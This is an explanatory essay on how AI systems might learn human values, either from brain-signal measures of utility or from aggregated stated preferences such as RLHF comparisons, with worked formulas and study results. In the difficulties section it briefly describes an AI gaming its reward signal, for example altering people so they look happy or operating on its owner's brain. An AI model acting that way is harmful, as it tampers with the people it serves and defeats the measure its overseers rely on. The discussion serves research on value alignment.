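# Learning human values: measuring utility or aggregating stated preferences

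## What are the two routes to learning human values?

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system work out from evidence what people care about, so that it can act for them without a complete list of instructions. Any system that chooses between actions needs an objective, a standard for ranking results. A chess program's objective is to win, and a route planner's is a short drive. A system that gives advice, runs errands or manages a company needs an objective that covers almost everything its actions might affect, and nobody knows how to write such an objective down.

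In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines a chief executive who tells a very capable system to maximise profits. A human manager would assume that the usual bans on killing and stealing still applied. The system would respect them only to the extent that breaking them would lose money. The executive could add the bans to the instruction, but the list has no obvious end, and people are bad at saying what belongs on it. Hibbard cites experiments in which researchers showed men photographs of two women, asked which face they preferred, and sometimes handed them the photograph they had not chosen. Many of the men then explained why they had picked it. In machine translation, programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs built on experts' rules, and Hibbard expects the same to be true for values.

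A system could learn human values from two kinds of evidence. In direct measurement, designers measure how much things are worth to people, using brain signals, choices or the way experience feels while it lasts. Alternatively, they can ask people what they prefer and combine the answers. Both routes require working out what each person values, which is a psychological problem, and combining the results across people, which is a political one.

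| Step | Direct measurement | Aggregating stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Brain signals, purchases and other choices, moment-by-moment reports of feeling | Votes, ratings, survey answers, picks between two AI outputs |
| Infer | How strongly each person values each outcome | What the answers imply about options nobody asked about |
| Combine people | Choose a common unit, then add or average | Apply a voting rule, or pool all the answers and fit one score |
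| Optimise | The predicted total or average | The predicted score or ranking |

Even with a perfect measure of how much each person values each thing, a system serving two people would need a rule for trading off one person's values against the other's. A system that relies on stated preferences would have to guess what people want in cases the questions left out, even if everyone answered every question they were asked. It would also have to make those guesses from answers that people may have given carelessly because they were tired or flattered.

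Hibbard's own design covers every step from observing people to choosing actions, and it borrows from both routes by asking people for their preferences and getting the answers as amounts. One system watches people without acting and builds a model of the world, including the people in it. Another system asks each modelled person to score a possible future between 0 and 1, averages the scores over everyone, and chooses actions that lead to a high average.

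### From the pleasure meter to the ranking

Both routes are much older than AI. When the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote about "utility" in 1789, he meant pleasure and pain, which he thought came in quantities. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would record the level of a person's pleasure from moment to moment. According to Colander (2007), *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility*, Edgeworth argued that utility was directly measurable and looked to new work in "physio-psychology" for a way to measure it. From about 1900, with Vilfredo Pareto, economists began instead to rebuild their theory on ordinal data, which show only which option is better, and to do without cardinal data, which also show by how much. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, give the two standard reasons for dropping pleasure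 from the theory, which are that nobody can observe it and that a rational person's choices already contain all the information an economist needs.

Kahneman and his co-authors rejected both reasons and revived the meter as a research programme. In *Living, and thinking about it* (2005), Kahneman and Riis thought the best candidate for a physiological measure was the difference in electrical activity between the left and right front of the brain. They judged a portable instrument feasible but not yet available. The question arose in AI at about the same time, when Hibbard proposed in 2001 that a system should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and treat it as a reward. His book, first published in 2014, takes up the problem in mathematical detail. *Value Learning*, an essay series on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, examines whether it is feasible to give an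 AI system the correct utility function.

### What "utility" and "preference" can mean

Economists and psychologists use "utility" to mean different things. Decision utility is a set of numbers that represents a person's choices, with a higher number for the option chosen. Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One toaster works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. They therefore have equal decision utility for him, although the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

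People with normal memories show a milder form of the same gap. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and afterwards rated the procedure as a whole. The average of the worst moment and the final moments correlated with the overall rating at 0.67. The length of the procedure, which varied widely, correlated with it at 0.03. In a larger trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable and served no medical purpose, but those patients remembered the procedure as less bad. Adding up discomfort over time would make the longer procedure look worse, while a questionnaire given afterwards would make it look better. A designer who decides to measure experience therefore still has to choose between these measures. The 1997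 paper's formal theory adds up the moments, but only for cases where a separate value judgement has already picked out experience as the thing that matters.

The remaining distinction is between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they prefer or would pay, without having to act on it. A revealed preference is what their choices imply they prefer. If someone tells a pollster that she would pay more for free-range eggs but then buys cheaper ones that aren't free-range, her stated and revealed preferences differ.

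It is not always obvious which kind of evidence a method uses. The standard training method for chatbots relies on people marking one answer as better than another. On the definitions above, these judgments are stated preferences and have the weaknesses of surveys, because the people usually make them for pay and never have to live with the consequences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless traces the method to the theory of revealed preference.

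### What choices between lotteries add

A bare ranking looks too thin to say how much anything is worth. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between lotteries contain a good deal more. A lottery in this sense is any option whose possible outcomes come with known probabilities. Their theorem puts four conditions on a person's choices:

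1. Given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Her preferences do not run in a circle.
3. If she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
4. If she prefers one lottery to another, she still does after someone mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion.

A person who meets all four chooses as if she had a utility function u, a number for each outcome, and always took the lottery with the highest expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, that quantity is

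U(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

The numbers come from choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. Suppose Anna ranks a seaside holiday above a mountain holiday, and a mountain holiday above staying at home. We set u(seaside) = 1 and u(home) = 0, then offer her either the mountains for certain or a gamble that gives the seaside with probability p and home otherwise. We adjust p until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.7, then u(mountains) = 0.7. The step in utility from home to the mountains is then more than twice the step from the mountains to the seaside, which is cardinal information that her ranking did not contain.

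The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, though. Any other function

u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than 0,

represents Anna's choices equally well. With a = 50 and b = 10 her three options score 60, 45 and 10, and the ratio between the two steps stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way too.

This freedom matters for any system that serves more than one person. If all of Anna's numbers are multiplied by ten, they still describe the same choices, so her choices can't show that she cares more about holidays than her brother does. Her 0.7 is also a decision utility, which mixes how much she likes mountains with how she feels about risk. A more cautious person with the same tastes would require a higher p. People break the four conditions often enough that recovering utility from their behaviour is a subject in itself. For experienced utility, *Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and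 Narens, 2019) proposes a related theorem that uses time instead of chance. An hour divided between two experiences replaces von Neumann and Morgenstern's gamble between two prizes.

### How comparisons become a reward

The most familiar working example of the stated-preference route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it where no answer key exists. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on the method, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude and one by ChatGPT, and asks which is better. Nobody can look that up. RLHF puts human judgement in the place of the missing key, in three steps:

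1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. The developers collect many such picks.
2. They train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score, so that its scores agree with the picks as well as possible.
3. They adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers earn high scores.

Developers vary the recipe. Some let another AI model do the rating, and some train on the picks without a separate reward model.

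Step 2 needs a link between scores and picks, because raters disagree with each other and with themselves. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that the chance of a pick depends only on the difference between two utilities:

P(x preferred to y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to about 95%. The curve is S-shaped and flattens as the probability nears 100%. Training adjusts the scores u to make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

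The model therefore derives amounts from data that record only which option a rater chose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did this using the probabilities in the gambles they offered, while Bradley–Terry uses how often raters pick each option. As before, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, but the formula fixes the unit, since a one-point lead must mean a 73% chance of being chosen. The unit measures how reliably raters choose x over y, which can differ from how much better x is. For example, almost everyone prefers a letter without a spelling mistake to the same letter with one, so the fitted lead will be large even when the mistake matters very little.

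This step also combines different people's preferences, without anyone having to choose a voting rule. If 73% of the picks favour x, that may be because each rater wavers, or because 73% of the raters always want x and the rest never do. A single score does not distinguish these cases. Lambert adds that raters' preferences can shift as they work through a long series of examples, although the training treats each pick as independent. He says that, at best, the method compresses many dimensions of preference into a single number.

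### Five difficulties

Both routes require designers to separate values from mistakes, decide whose values count and which ones, compare values between people, extend values to new situations, and keep a measure valid once a system optimises it.

A man buys a year's gym membership in January and goes twice. He may value fitness and be making a mistake by staying on the sofa, or he may value his evenings on the sofa and have made a mistake by buying the membership. His bank statement and the gym's records fit both explanations equally well, and another year of records would not help. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption about what counts as a person's value and what counts as their error, and we can't get it from observation alone. Asking the man adds evidence but leaves the same ambiguity, since people also say "I value fitness" when they would like it to be true.

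When parents ask an assistant to plan their teenage son's weekend, it has to decide whose values count, and which ones. The parents have wishes, and so do the son and the neighbours who will hear his drums. The son wants to pass his exams but also to sleep until noon. AI research tends to leave both questions open. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow. Their sample is tilted towards preference methods because they drew it from papers that cite four landmark works, most of them about training AI systems from human feedback. Pairs of annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but the gap is wide enough that a fair amount of annotator error would not close it.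 Smart and colleagues also quote a 2022 paper on training GPT-3, in which Ouyang and colleagues state more frankly that their procedure had aligned the model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

Two flatmates disagree about the bedroom window. One says that having it open matters 9 out of 10 to her, and the other says that having it shut matters 6 out of 10 to him. We can conclude that she cares more only if they use the scale the same way, and she may give everything a 9. This is the problem of interpersonal comparison. Better instruments do not automatically solve it, because readings from each person's brain would also need a common unit. Hibbard sets a common scale by assumption, limiting every score to the range from 0 to 1, which he compares to "one person, one vote". He concedes that there is no rigorous basis for simply adding people's scores, but he adds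 them anyway because a powerful system that could not combine people's values would have to serve one person, making that person a dictator.

Extending values to new situations is also hard, because much of what an assistant has learned in one situation won't apply in another. An assistant that learned a couple's taste in restaurants from two hundred dinners may then have to help them choose a care home for a parent. Knowing that they dislike noise and will pay for good service will still help. But the couple may have no settled preference for the assistant to learn until they visit a few places. People also change over time. Hibbard would have the system relearn human values at regular intervals, on the grounds that nobody today would want the world run on the prejudices of past centuries.

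The last difficulty also arises in hotels. When a manager ties bonuses to guests' review scores, receptionists soon start handing out chocolates with the review form and mentioning that anything below a ten counts as a failure. The scores rise, but the rooms don't improve. The score was a fair guide to the quality of the stay until staff began working to raise it. A capable AI system would have more ways to raise a score than a receptionist has. Hibbard came to see this problem in his own 2001 proposal, because a system that earns its reward from happy faces may alter people so that they look happy. His example is a machine that performs brain surgery on its owner. In his revised design, people as they are now judge each possible future, so the system gains nothing by changing what they will think later. This protects people from tampering, but it does not by itself protect against errors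 in the system's model of them. A search for the highest predicted score will favour futures whose scores the model overestimates.

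## Can value be read from brain signals?

The most literal way to measure value directly is to put a person in a brain scanner. Most of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood. Oxygen-rich blood flows to active nerve cells, so the scanner detects their activity indirectly and a few seconds late. Every second or two, it produces a number for each of many thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. The scanner doesn't identify any of these numbers as value, so researchers have to make that interpretation.

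### Building a brain measure of value

*Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (Cross, Webb and O’Doherty, 2025), a preprint about how people value pairs of goods, follows the usual procedure:

1. Before the scan, each participant bids for snacks and small household goods, alone and in pairs.
2. In the scanner, she sees the same items and pairs one at a time and chooses between each one and a sum of money.
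3. The researchers fit a model that predicts her bids from the activity in her voxels.
4. They test the model on a stretch of scanning that they left out of the fitting.

The bids come from an auction called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. The participant gets $20 and bids on an item. A computer then draws a price at random between $0 and $20. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she buys the item at that price, and otherwise she keeps her money. Her best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to her. Suppose a mug is worth $6 to her. If she bids $9 and the price is $8, she pays $8 for a $6 mug. If she bids $4 and the price is $5, she misses the chance to buy a $6 mug for $5.

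The model in step 3 is a weighted sum of voxel activity:

predicted bid = w₀ + w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + … + wₙ·aₙ,

where each a is the activity of one voxel and each w is a weight. With many voxels and comparatively few trials, a model that could use any weights it liked would match the bids by fitting noise. Cross and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

(sum of squared prediction errors) + λ·(sum of squared weights).

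The second term keeps the weights small. The test in step 4 shows whether the model has learned a lasting pattern or a coincidence.

This is a measure of value only because the researchers fitted it to bids. If they had fitted the same voxels to each item's weight, they would have a brain measure of weight. Any error in the bids therefore carries over to the measure. Suppose a participant offers $8 for a phone charger because she wrongly thinks it fits her phone. A perfect decoder would predict $8 from her brain signals, because the researchers trained it to predict bids. A decoder fitted to choices or ratings has the same problem.

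Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2023), in *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates*, describe a protocol for inferring subjective value from what a person or monkey chooses. They specify that "subjective" refers to the value an individual gives a reward, not to how the reward feels. So they infer decision utility from behaviour first, then look for it in the brain.

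Fitting a model to bids can still remove some errors. If someone bids $5 for a snack one day and $7 the next, a model fitted to hundreds of bids will average out some of that variation, and its estimate could be closer to the person's settled valuation than either bid. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. Cross and colleagues asked participants not to eat for four hours beforehand so that the food would be worth something to them, which means a decoder trained on those bids estimates what food is worth to hungry people.

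Thermometers started out in a similar position. People first trusted them because their readings roughly matched how hot things felt. They later trusted thermometers over touch, because different thermometers agreed with each other and with fixed points such as the melting point of ice. Researchers could likewise trust a brain measure of value over a person's bids if they could check it against something independent of choices and reports, but neuroscience has no agreed check of this kind.

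### The subjective value signal

*The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) pooled 206 fMRI studies of subjective value and found two regions where activity mostly rises as value rises. One is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain. The other is the ventral striatum, which lies deeper and receives a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. According to the summary accompanying the study's brain maps in the archive NeuroVault (2015), the pattern appears both when people face a decision and when they receive the result, and for money as well as for basic rewards such as food. Another meta-analysis, *Informatic parcellation of the network involved in the computation of subjective value* (2013), also identifies these two regions as central, along with the posterior cingulate cortex, which lies further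 back.

The pooled experiments defined value in many ways, and receiving a prize involves more than valuing it. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) therefore restricted their meta-analysis, *Economic value in the Brain*, to experiments that used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction. Its conference abstract reports 24 such studies with 731 participants, about 30 per study. Higher bids went with more activity in the ventral striatum on both sides of the brain and in parts of the right prefrontal cortex.

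All these meta-analyses pool the locations where experiments found an effect. When dozens of laboratories find an effect in the same location, the signal is very probably real, but that does not show how accurately anyone could read a particular person's values from it.

Experiments that predict behaviour come closer to answering whether value can be read from brain signals. In *Choice from Non-Choice*, Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011) scanned people who were only looking at goods and had nothing to decide. Activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex during the viewing predicted which of the same items the participants chose later, outside the scanner. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014) extends the approach to items that were not used to fit the model and to new groups of people. The approach is useful where people have never had the chance to choose,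 and it shows that the signal is more than a by-product of pressing a button. But the predictions are still tested against choices, so if the participants chose badly, a successful prediction reproduces the bad choice.

Decoding accuracy can be modest. Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, predicted which of two food packages people would choose with up to 61.2% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. They got this figure from a visual area and from the superior frontal gyrus, on the upper surface of the frontal lobe. So a decoder can predict choices better than chance without using the two regions that the meta-analyses single out.

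One problem is that an assistant needs to know what one person values, and fMRI works best on averages. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues warn that signals from outside the visual system are usually too weak to reach statistical significance in an individual, and they advise averaging over at least 20 people. Cross and colleagues tried to get around this by collecting more data per person. They scanned only 14 participants, but each completed more than 900 trials over three days. In several prefrontal regions, a decoder trained on single items predicted bids for pairs better than chance, and one trained on pairs did the same for single items. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the decoder trained on single items predicted bids for pairs, but the reverse test was not significant.

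Cross and colleagues found that a relative scale fitted activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex better than an absolute one. On the relative scale, each bid counts by how far it lies above or below the average for its kind, single item or pair. This is their most awkward result for a value learner, because a given level of activity would always stand for the same number of dollars only if the scale were absolute.

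Participants bid $3.34 on average for a single food item (standard deviation $3.30) and $5.96 for a pair of foods (standard deviation $4.44). A $6 snack was about 0.8 standard deviations above the average snack, while a $6 pair was almost exactly average. On a relative scale, the single snack produces the stronger signal, although the person would pay the same for either. Items and pairs came up in random order, so the rescaling must happen within seconds. To convert the activity back into dollars, a system would have to know what the person was comparing the item with.

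### Human lives and money

Most of these experiments use things sold in shops, although *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* also covers environmental public goods. Some neuroscientists think that the brain puts every kind of option on a common scale. If they are right, a decoder trained on snacks might also work for more important things.

Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, tested this with 25 students in Zurich. In the financial task, the students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs after a delay of up to 180 days. In the moral task, they read about a coma patient whose organs could save one to ten other people, and chose whether to end the patient's life support or let the others die. The patient's criminal record ranged from none to serial killing.

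To get a number for each option, Ugazio and colleagues fitted a formula to the choices:

value = amount / (1 + K·delay).

The delay is the student's own rating, from 0 to 100, of how long the wait seemed. K is a personal constant that sets how quickly the value falls with waiting. For a student with K = 0.01, 100 francs at the end of a wait rated 100 are worth 50 francs today. In the moral version, lives replace francs and the student's rating of the patient's record replaces the delay. The formula fitted both sets of choices closely. The researchers then looked for brain regions whose activity varied with the resulting numbers from trial to trial.

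Financial values correlated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, as earlier literature would suggest. Moral values correlated with activity in a different set of regions, including the right temporo-parietal junction, an area on the side of the brain, towards the back, that often responds when people think about other people. A search for regions that correlated with both kinds of value found none. A student's financial choices also didn't predict her moral ones, because the two personal constants had a correlation of −0.05.

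This is some evidence against a single signal, but 25 people are too few to conclude much from not finding one. The moral task also differed from the financial one in more than its moral content, since it involved other people and medical decisions. And the activity that rose with the value of saving the larger group was not significantly stronger for lives than for money. Ugazio and colleagues point out that other studies do find a combined value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when people have to trade money against harm to someone else. Perhaps the brain computes moral values elsewhere and combines them with material ones only when a decision requires it. If so, a decoder trained on how people value snacks, using signals from one region, could miss much of how they value lives.

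### What the signal stands for

A strong response can also mean that something is important without being good. An approaching lorry, for example, grabs attention because it is dangerous. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* uses rewards and punishments to separate value from salience, the power to grab attention, in 18 participants. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed value and showed no significant effect of salience. Activity in the ventral striatum followed both, so a system that treated every rise there as a sign of value would sometimes mistake a threat for something good.

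Even if we could filter out salience, we would still have to separate wanting from liking, which we often don't distinguish in ordinary speech. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses "wanting" for the pull that a reward exerts on behaviour and "liking" for the pleasure it gives. In 1998 he and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the striatum. The rats would not eat and would have starved without help, but when researchers put sugar water on their tongues, they licked their lips just as healthy rats do. In later experiments, mice with unusually high dopamine pursued a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice but showed no more sign of enjoying it. Berridge and Robinson explain addiction as "wanting" that keeps growing after "liking" has stopped growing.

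A woman might unlock her phone forty times in an evening and enjoy almost none of it. A decoder fitted to her choices would assign the phone a high value, while one fitted to her ratings of pleasure would assign it a low value. The ventral striatum plays a part in both wanting and liking, so the location of the activity doesn't show which one a decoder has picked up. She may also have a considered wish to spend her evenings reading. Berridge treats deliberate goals like this as distinct from the cue-driven pull he calls "wanting", and neither decoder would necessarily detect them.

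Then there is the step from "this region is active" to "this person is valuing something". Experiments show how often a region becomes active when people value things. A system in someone's home would need the reverse probability, which also depends on how often the region becomes active for other reasons. Suppose a region is active in 80% of the moments when a person is weighing up an option and in 40% of all other moments, and that she spends a fifth of her time weighing up options. These are invented numbers, but they make the arithmetic easy:

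P(valuing | active) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 1/3.

The activity would mean something other than value two times out of three. The problem is smaller in a laboratory, because the experimenter has shown the person a snack on a screen and asked for a decision.

Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may not reflect value. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined 466 experiments and found that the central part of this region belongs to two networks. One responds to subjective value. The other, the default mode network, becomes more active when people have no particular task and their minds can wander. A decoder that uses a detailed pattern across many voxels may be able to distinguish valuing from daydreaming, but it would have to be tested on people who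 are daydreaming. Researchers also disagree about what the region does. Mallio, Buoso and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, cite a 2021 experiment by Lee and colleagues which suggests that it may give priority to whatever information is relevant to the task.

### Human reward as a target for AI

If all these measurement problems were solvable, would a reward signal in the brain be the right thing for an AI system to serve? The philosopher Patrick Butlin asks a version of this question in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). He starts by observing that people value things in several ways. We have desires and preferences of different kinds. If our brains learn by reinforcement, as much of neuroscience assumes, we also have reward functions, which determine what counts as a success in learning.

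A reward function is an attractive target for an AI system to learn because many of our preferences depend on it. Someone who has never tried olives may prefer to avoid them because she expects to dislike them. If she tries them and finds them rewarding, her preference changes but her reward function stays the same. An AI system that knew her reward function could have recommended olives from the start, without copying preferences based on her false beliefs about what she will enjoy.

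Butlin thinks there is some reason to believe that powerful AI agents with this target would help people lead good lives, but he considers the claim very uncertain because it depends on empirical and conceptual questions that psychology has not settled. It is unclear, for example, how much human reward functions cover. They might include little more than food, warmth and the absence of pain, or they might extend to friendship and finding things out. A system that served the narrow version would keep people comfortable but neglect most of what they live for. An activity can also be reinforcing without benefiting the person who does it. Slot machines reinforce gambling very effectively, but few gamblers would say that playing more makes their lives better.

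Measuring the subjective value signal does not answer these questions, because researchers define the signal as brain activity that correlates with people's choices. Activity that rises with a person's bid for olives could reflect her reward function, her beliefs about olives or both.

### Training agents on brain signals

Another group of researchers has set aside the search for value in general and asks only whether the brain activity of someone watching a machine can help the machine learn. They present their work as a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which nobody has to press a button or rank two answers. This could help people who cannot easily speak or move.

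One approach uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. When someone sees a mistake, a characteristic wave, the error-related potential, appears within a fraction of a second. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis, used this wave to train a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a red can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a bottle, a cereal box or some bread. A decoder estimated the probability p that a stretch of EEG contained an error wave and turned it into a reward of

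r = 1 − p.

If the decoder was 80% sure that the watcher had seen an error, the arm received a reward of 0.2. Kim combined this signal with ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

The decoder was right between 70% and 90% of the time for most of the 12 people in the data. Kim trained it by leaving out one person at a time, so the wave seems similar enough between people for a decoder to transfer. In the last third of training, arms with the EEG reward succeeded in 39% of attempts and arms with a detailed hand-written reward in 54%, while arms rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions never succeeded. Kim calls the EEG result comparable to the hand-written one. The gap is not small, but results varied so much between runs that its true size is hard to estimate.

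Kim took the 12 people's EEG from an existing dataset, recorded while they watched a real robot, and replayed it during the simulation. They never saw the simulated arm, so a rule in the simulation, rather than a human observer, presumably decided which of its moves should count as errors. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from a signal as noisy as decoded EEG, but not that the arm learned what those 12 people wanted from it.

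Researchers at Tufts University use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) instead. A headband shines infrared light through the forehead and measures changes in blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex. The signal is several seconds slower than EEG, but movement disrupts it less and the device is portable. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), 25 people watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the video game Flappy Bird. In the watching version, the program played well until a random point, then badly. The researchers trained decoders to tell from the watcher's blood oxygen whether the play was good or bad or, in a harder task, whether it was good, poor or terrible.

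They scored the decoders with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Averaged over the tasks, decoders trained on many people together reached 0.67 on the easier version and 0.46 on the harder one. How well a decoder did depended heavily on whose brain it had to read:

| Whose data the decoder had to read | Good or bad | Good, poor or terrible |
|---|---|---|
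| One person, after training on that person alone | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| People whose other data were in the training set | 0.61–0.72 | 0.35–0.51 |
| A new person | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
| A new person, after extra training on a fifth of their data | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

For a new person, the decoder did about as well as chance. Santaniello and colleagues report that extra training on the new person's data raised the scores for the easier version by 17%, but the average over the six conditions rose only from 0.49 to 0.55. The scores for familiar people may also be somewhat too high. The decoder used overlapping windows of 5 to 7 seconds, so if neighbouring windows were split between the training and test data, some of the test data would also have appeared in training. An earlier report on the same project, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello,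 Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), gives higher scores for familiar people, about 77% and 72%, and describes the same difficulty in moving between people and between tasks.

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used brain signals to train a machine, which neither of those experiments had done a year earlier. It used recordings from 21 people and a simulated robot that had to pick up a cube and put it in the right place. When the decoded signal adjusted the robot's Q-values, which are estimates of how much reward an action will eventually bring, the robot learned faster than one that got the same recordings without the brain signal. When the signal adjusted the reward itself, as in Kim's thesis, it made little or no difference. The researchers also deliberately scrambled some of the decoder's output. The advantage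 from adjusting the Q-values shrank as they scrambled more, which is good evidence that the decoded signal was responsible for it.

The decoder was trained on labels based on the robot's behaviour. The finer gradings compared the robot's actions with those of several well-trained programs. Nobody asked the participants what they thought of the robot, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels need not match a participant's own judgement. If a participant preferred a slow and careful robot, the labels would still have marked her as approving of the fast one, and any sign of her disapproval would have gone into the data as noise. The researchers also had the labels before they had the decoder, so they could have given them directly to the robot. The method is useful only where no such labels exist, and it has not yet been tested there.

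The signal may also reflect attention and effort. Participants described watching the lander and the game as "boring", and their attention may have drifted. They reported more effort when they held the controls themselves, so a decoder for those sessions could be detecting effort instead of their judgment of the play.

At best, these signals show whether a machine seems to be doing well or badly at a task that somebody else chose. That is useful for teaching a robot arm to avoid a lemon, because almost everyone agrees that it should. But a person's values also cover whether she wants the can moved at all, what she would give up to have it moved, and whether it is hers to move, and the brain wave that appears when the arm hits the lemon doesn't show any of these.

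## Can utility be recovered from choices?

A brain decoder fitted to bids has the same flaws as the bids, and brain scans cost far more to collect, so a designer could work from choices alone. Economists and psychologists estimate utility from choices by asking carefully designed questions. AI researchers have added a method that needs only a record of what someone does. All these methods depend on a theory of how people make mistakes.

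### The standard gamble and the auction

The question that gave Anna's mountain holiday a utility of 0.7 was a standard gamble. Health economists use the same method to value illnesses. To find the utility of living with chronic back pain, an interviewer takes four steps:

1. Set full health at 1 and death at 0.
2. Offer the patient a choice between keeping the back pain for certain and a treatment that cures her with probability p and otherwise kills her.
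3. Change p until she does not mind which she gets.
4. Record that p as the utility of living with back pain.

Step 4 follows because the two options have the same expected utility if the patient is indifferent, so u(back pain) = p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p. A patient who would accept the treatment at a 95% success rate, but no lower, gives back pain a utility of 0.95. The treatment is hypothetical, so her answer is a stated preference even though it looks like a choice. With small sums of money, an experimenter can actually run the gamble.

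The brain-scanning experiments priced snacks and household goods with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction, which doesn't require a gamble between prizes. A computer draws the price, and a participant's bid determines only whether she buys at that price. Her best bid is therefore what the item is worth to her, however the computer draws its prices.

The incentive is weak near the right answer, though. If every price between $0 and $20 is equally likely and she bids $9 for a mug that is worth $6 to her, she loses only when the price falls between $6 and $9. That happens 15% of the time, and she then overpays by $1.50 on average, so her expected loss is about 22 cents. In general the expected loss in dollars is

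(bid − value)² / 40.

A small error in a bid costs almost nothing, so someone placing her four-hundredth bid of the day has little reason to think hard about it. She still has more reason to than a survey respondent, who says what she would pay but never has to pay it.

The auction produces a sum of money, which doesn't show whether a second $100 is worth as much to her as the first. We can find that out with the standard gamble, but only if we know how she deals with probabilities.

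### How people weigh probabilities

Ben does not mind whether he gets $40 for certain or a 60% chance of $100. We set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, which gives

u($40) = 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60.

On this reading, Ben gets 0.60 of utility from the first $40 and only 0.40 from the next $60, so each of the first forty dollars is worth, on average, more than twice as much to him as each later one.

The calculation assumes that Ben treats 60% as 60%. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how much weight people give to the probabilities in such gambles. For gains, they fitted the curve

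w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

If γ were 1, people would weight every probability at its actual value. At 0.61, they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. The formula gives a probability of 0.60 a weight of about 0.47. If Ben weighs probabilities this way, u($40) is about 0.47, and each of the first forty dollars is worth only about a third more than each later one.

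The difference affects what an assistant should do for Ben. Suppose it must choose for him between $40 and a 55% chance of $100. If u($40) = 0.60, it should take the $40, because the gamble is worth only 0.55. If u($40) = 0.47, it should take the gamble. Ben would take the $40 in either case, since he considers the gamble equally good only at a 60% chance. If he mistakenly underrates a 55% chance, the assistant helps him by overruling him. But he may simply hate the thought of ending up with nothing when he could have had $40, in which case the assistant is gambling with his money against his wishes.

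Tversky and Kahneman's curve is based on the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed them a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and they marked which amounts they preferred to the gamble. A second, more closely spaced set of amounts then narrowed down the sum they valued as much as the gamble. For the typical student, a 5% chance of $100 was worth $14 and a 95% chance was worth $78. The students received a flat $25 and never played the gambles, but Tversky and Kahneman report that studies with real payouts had found the same main patterns.

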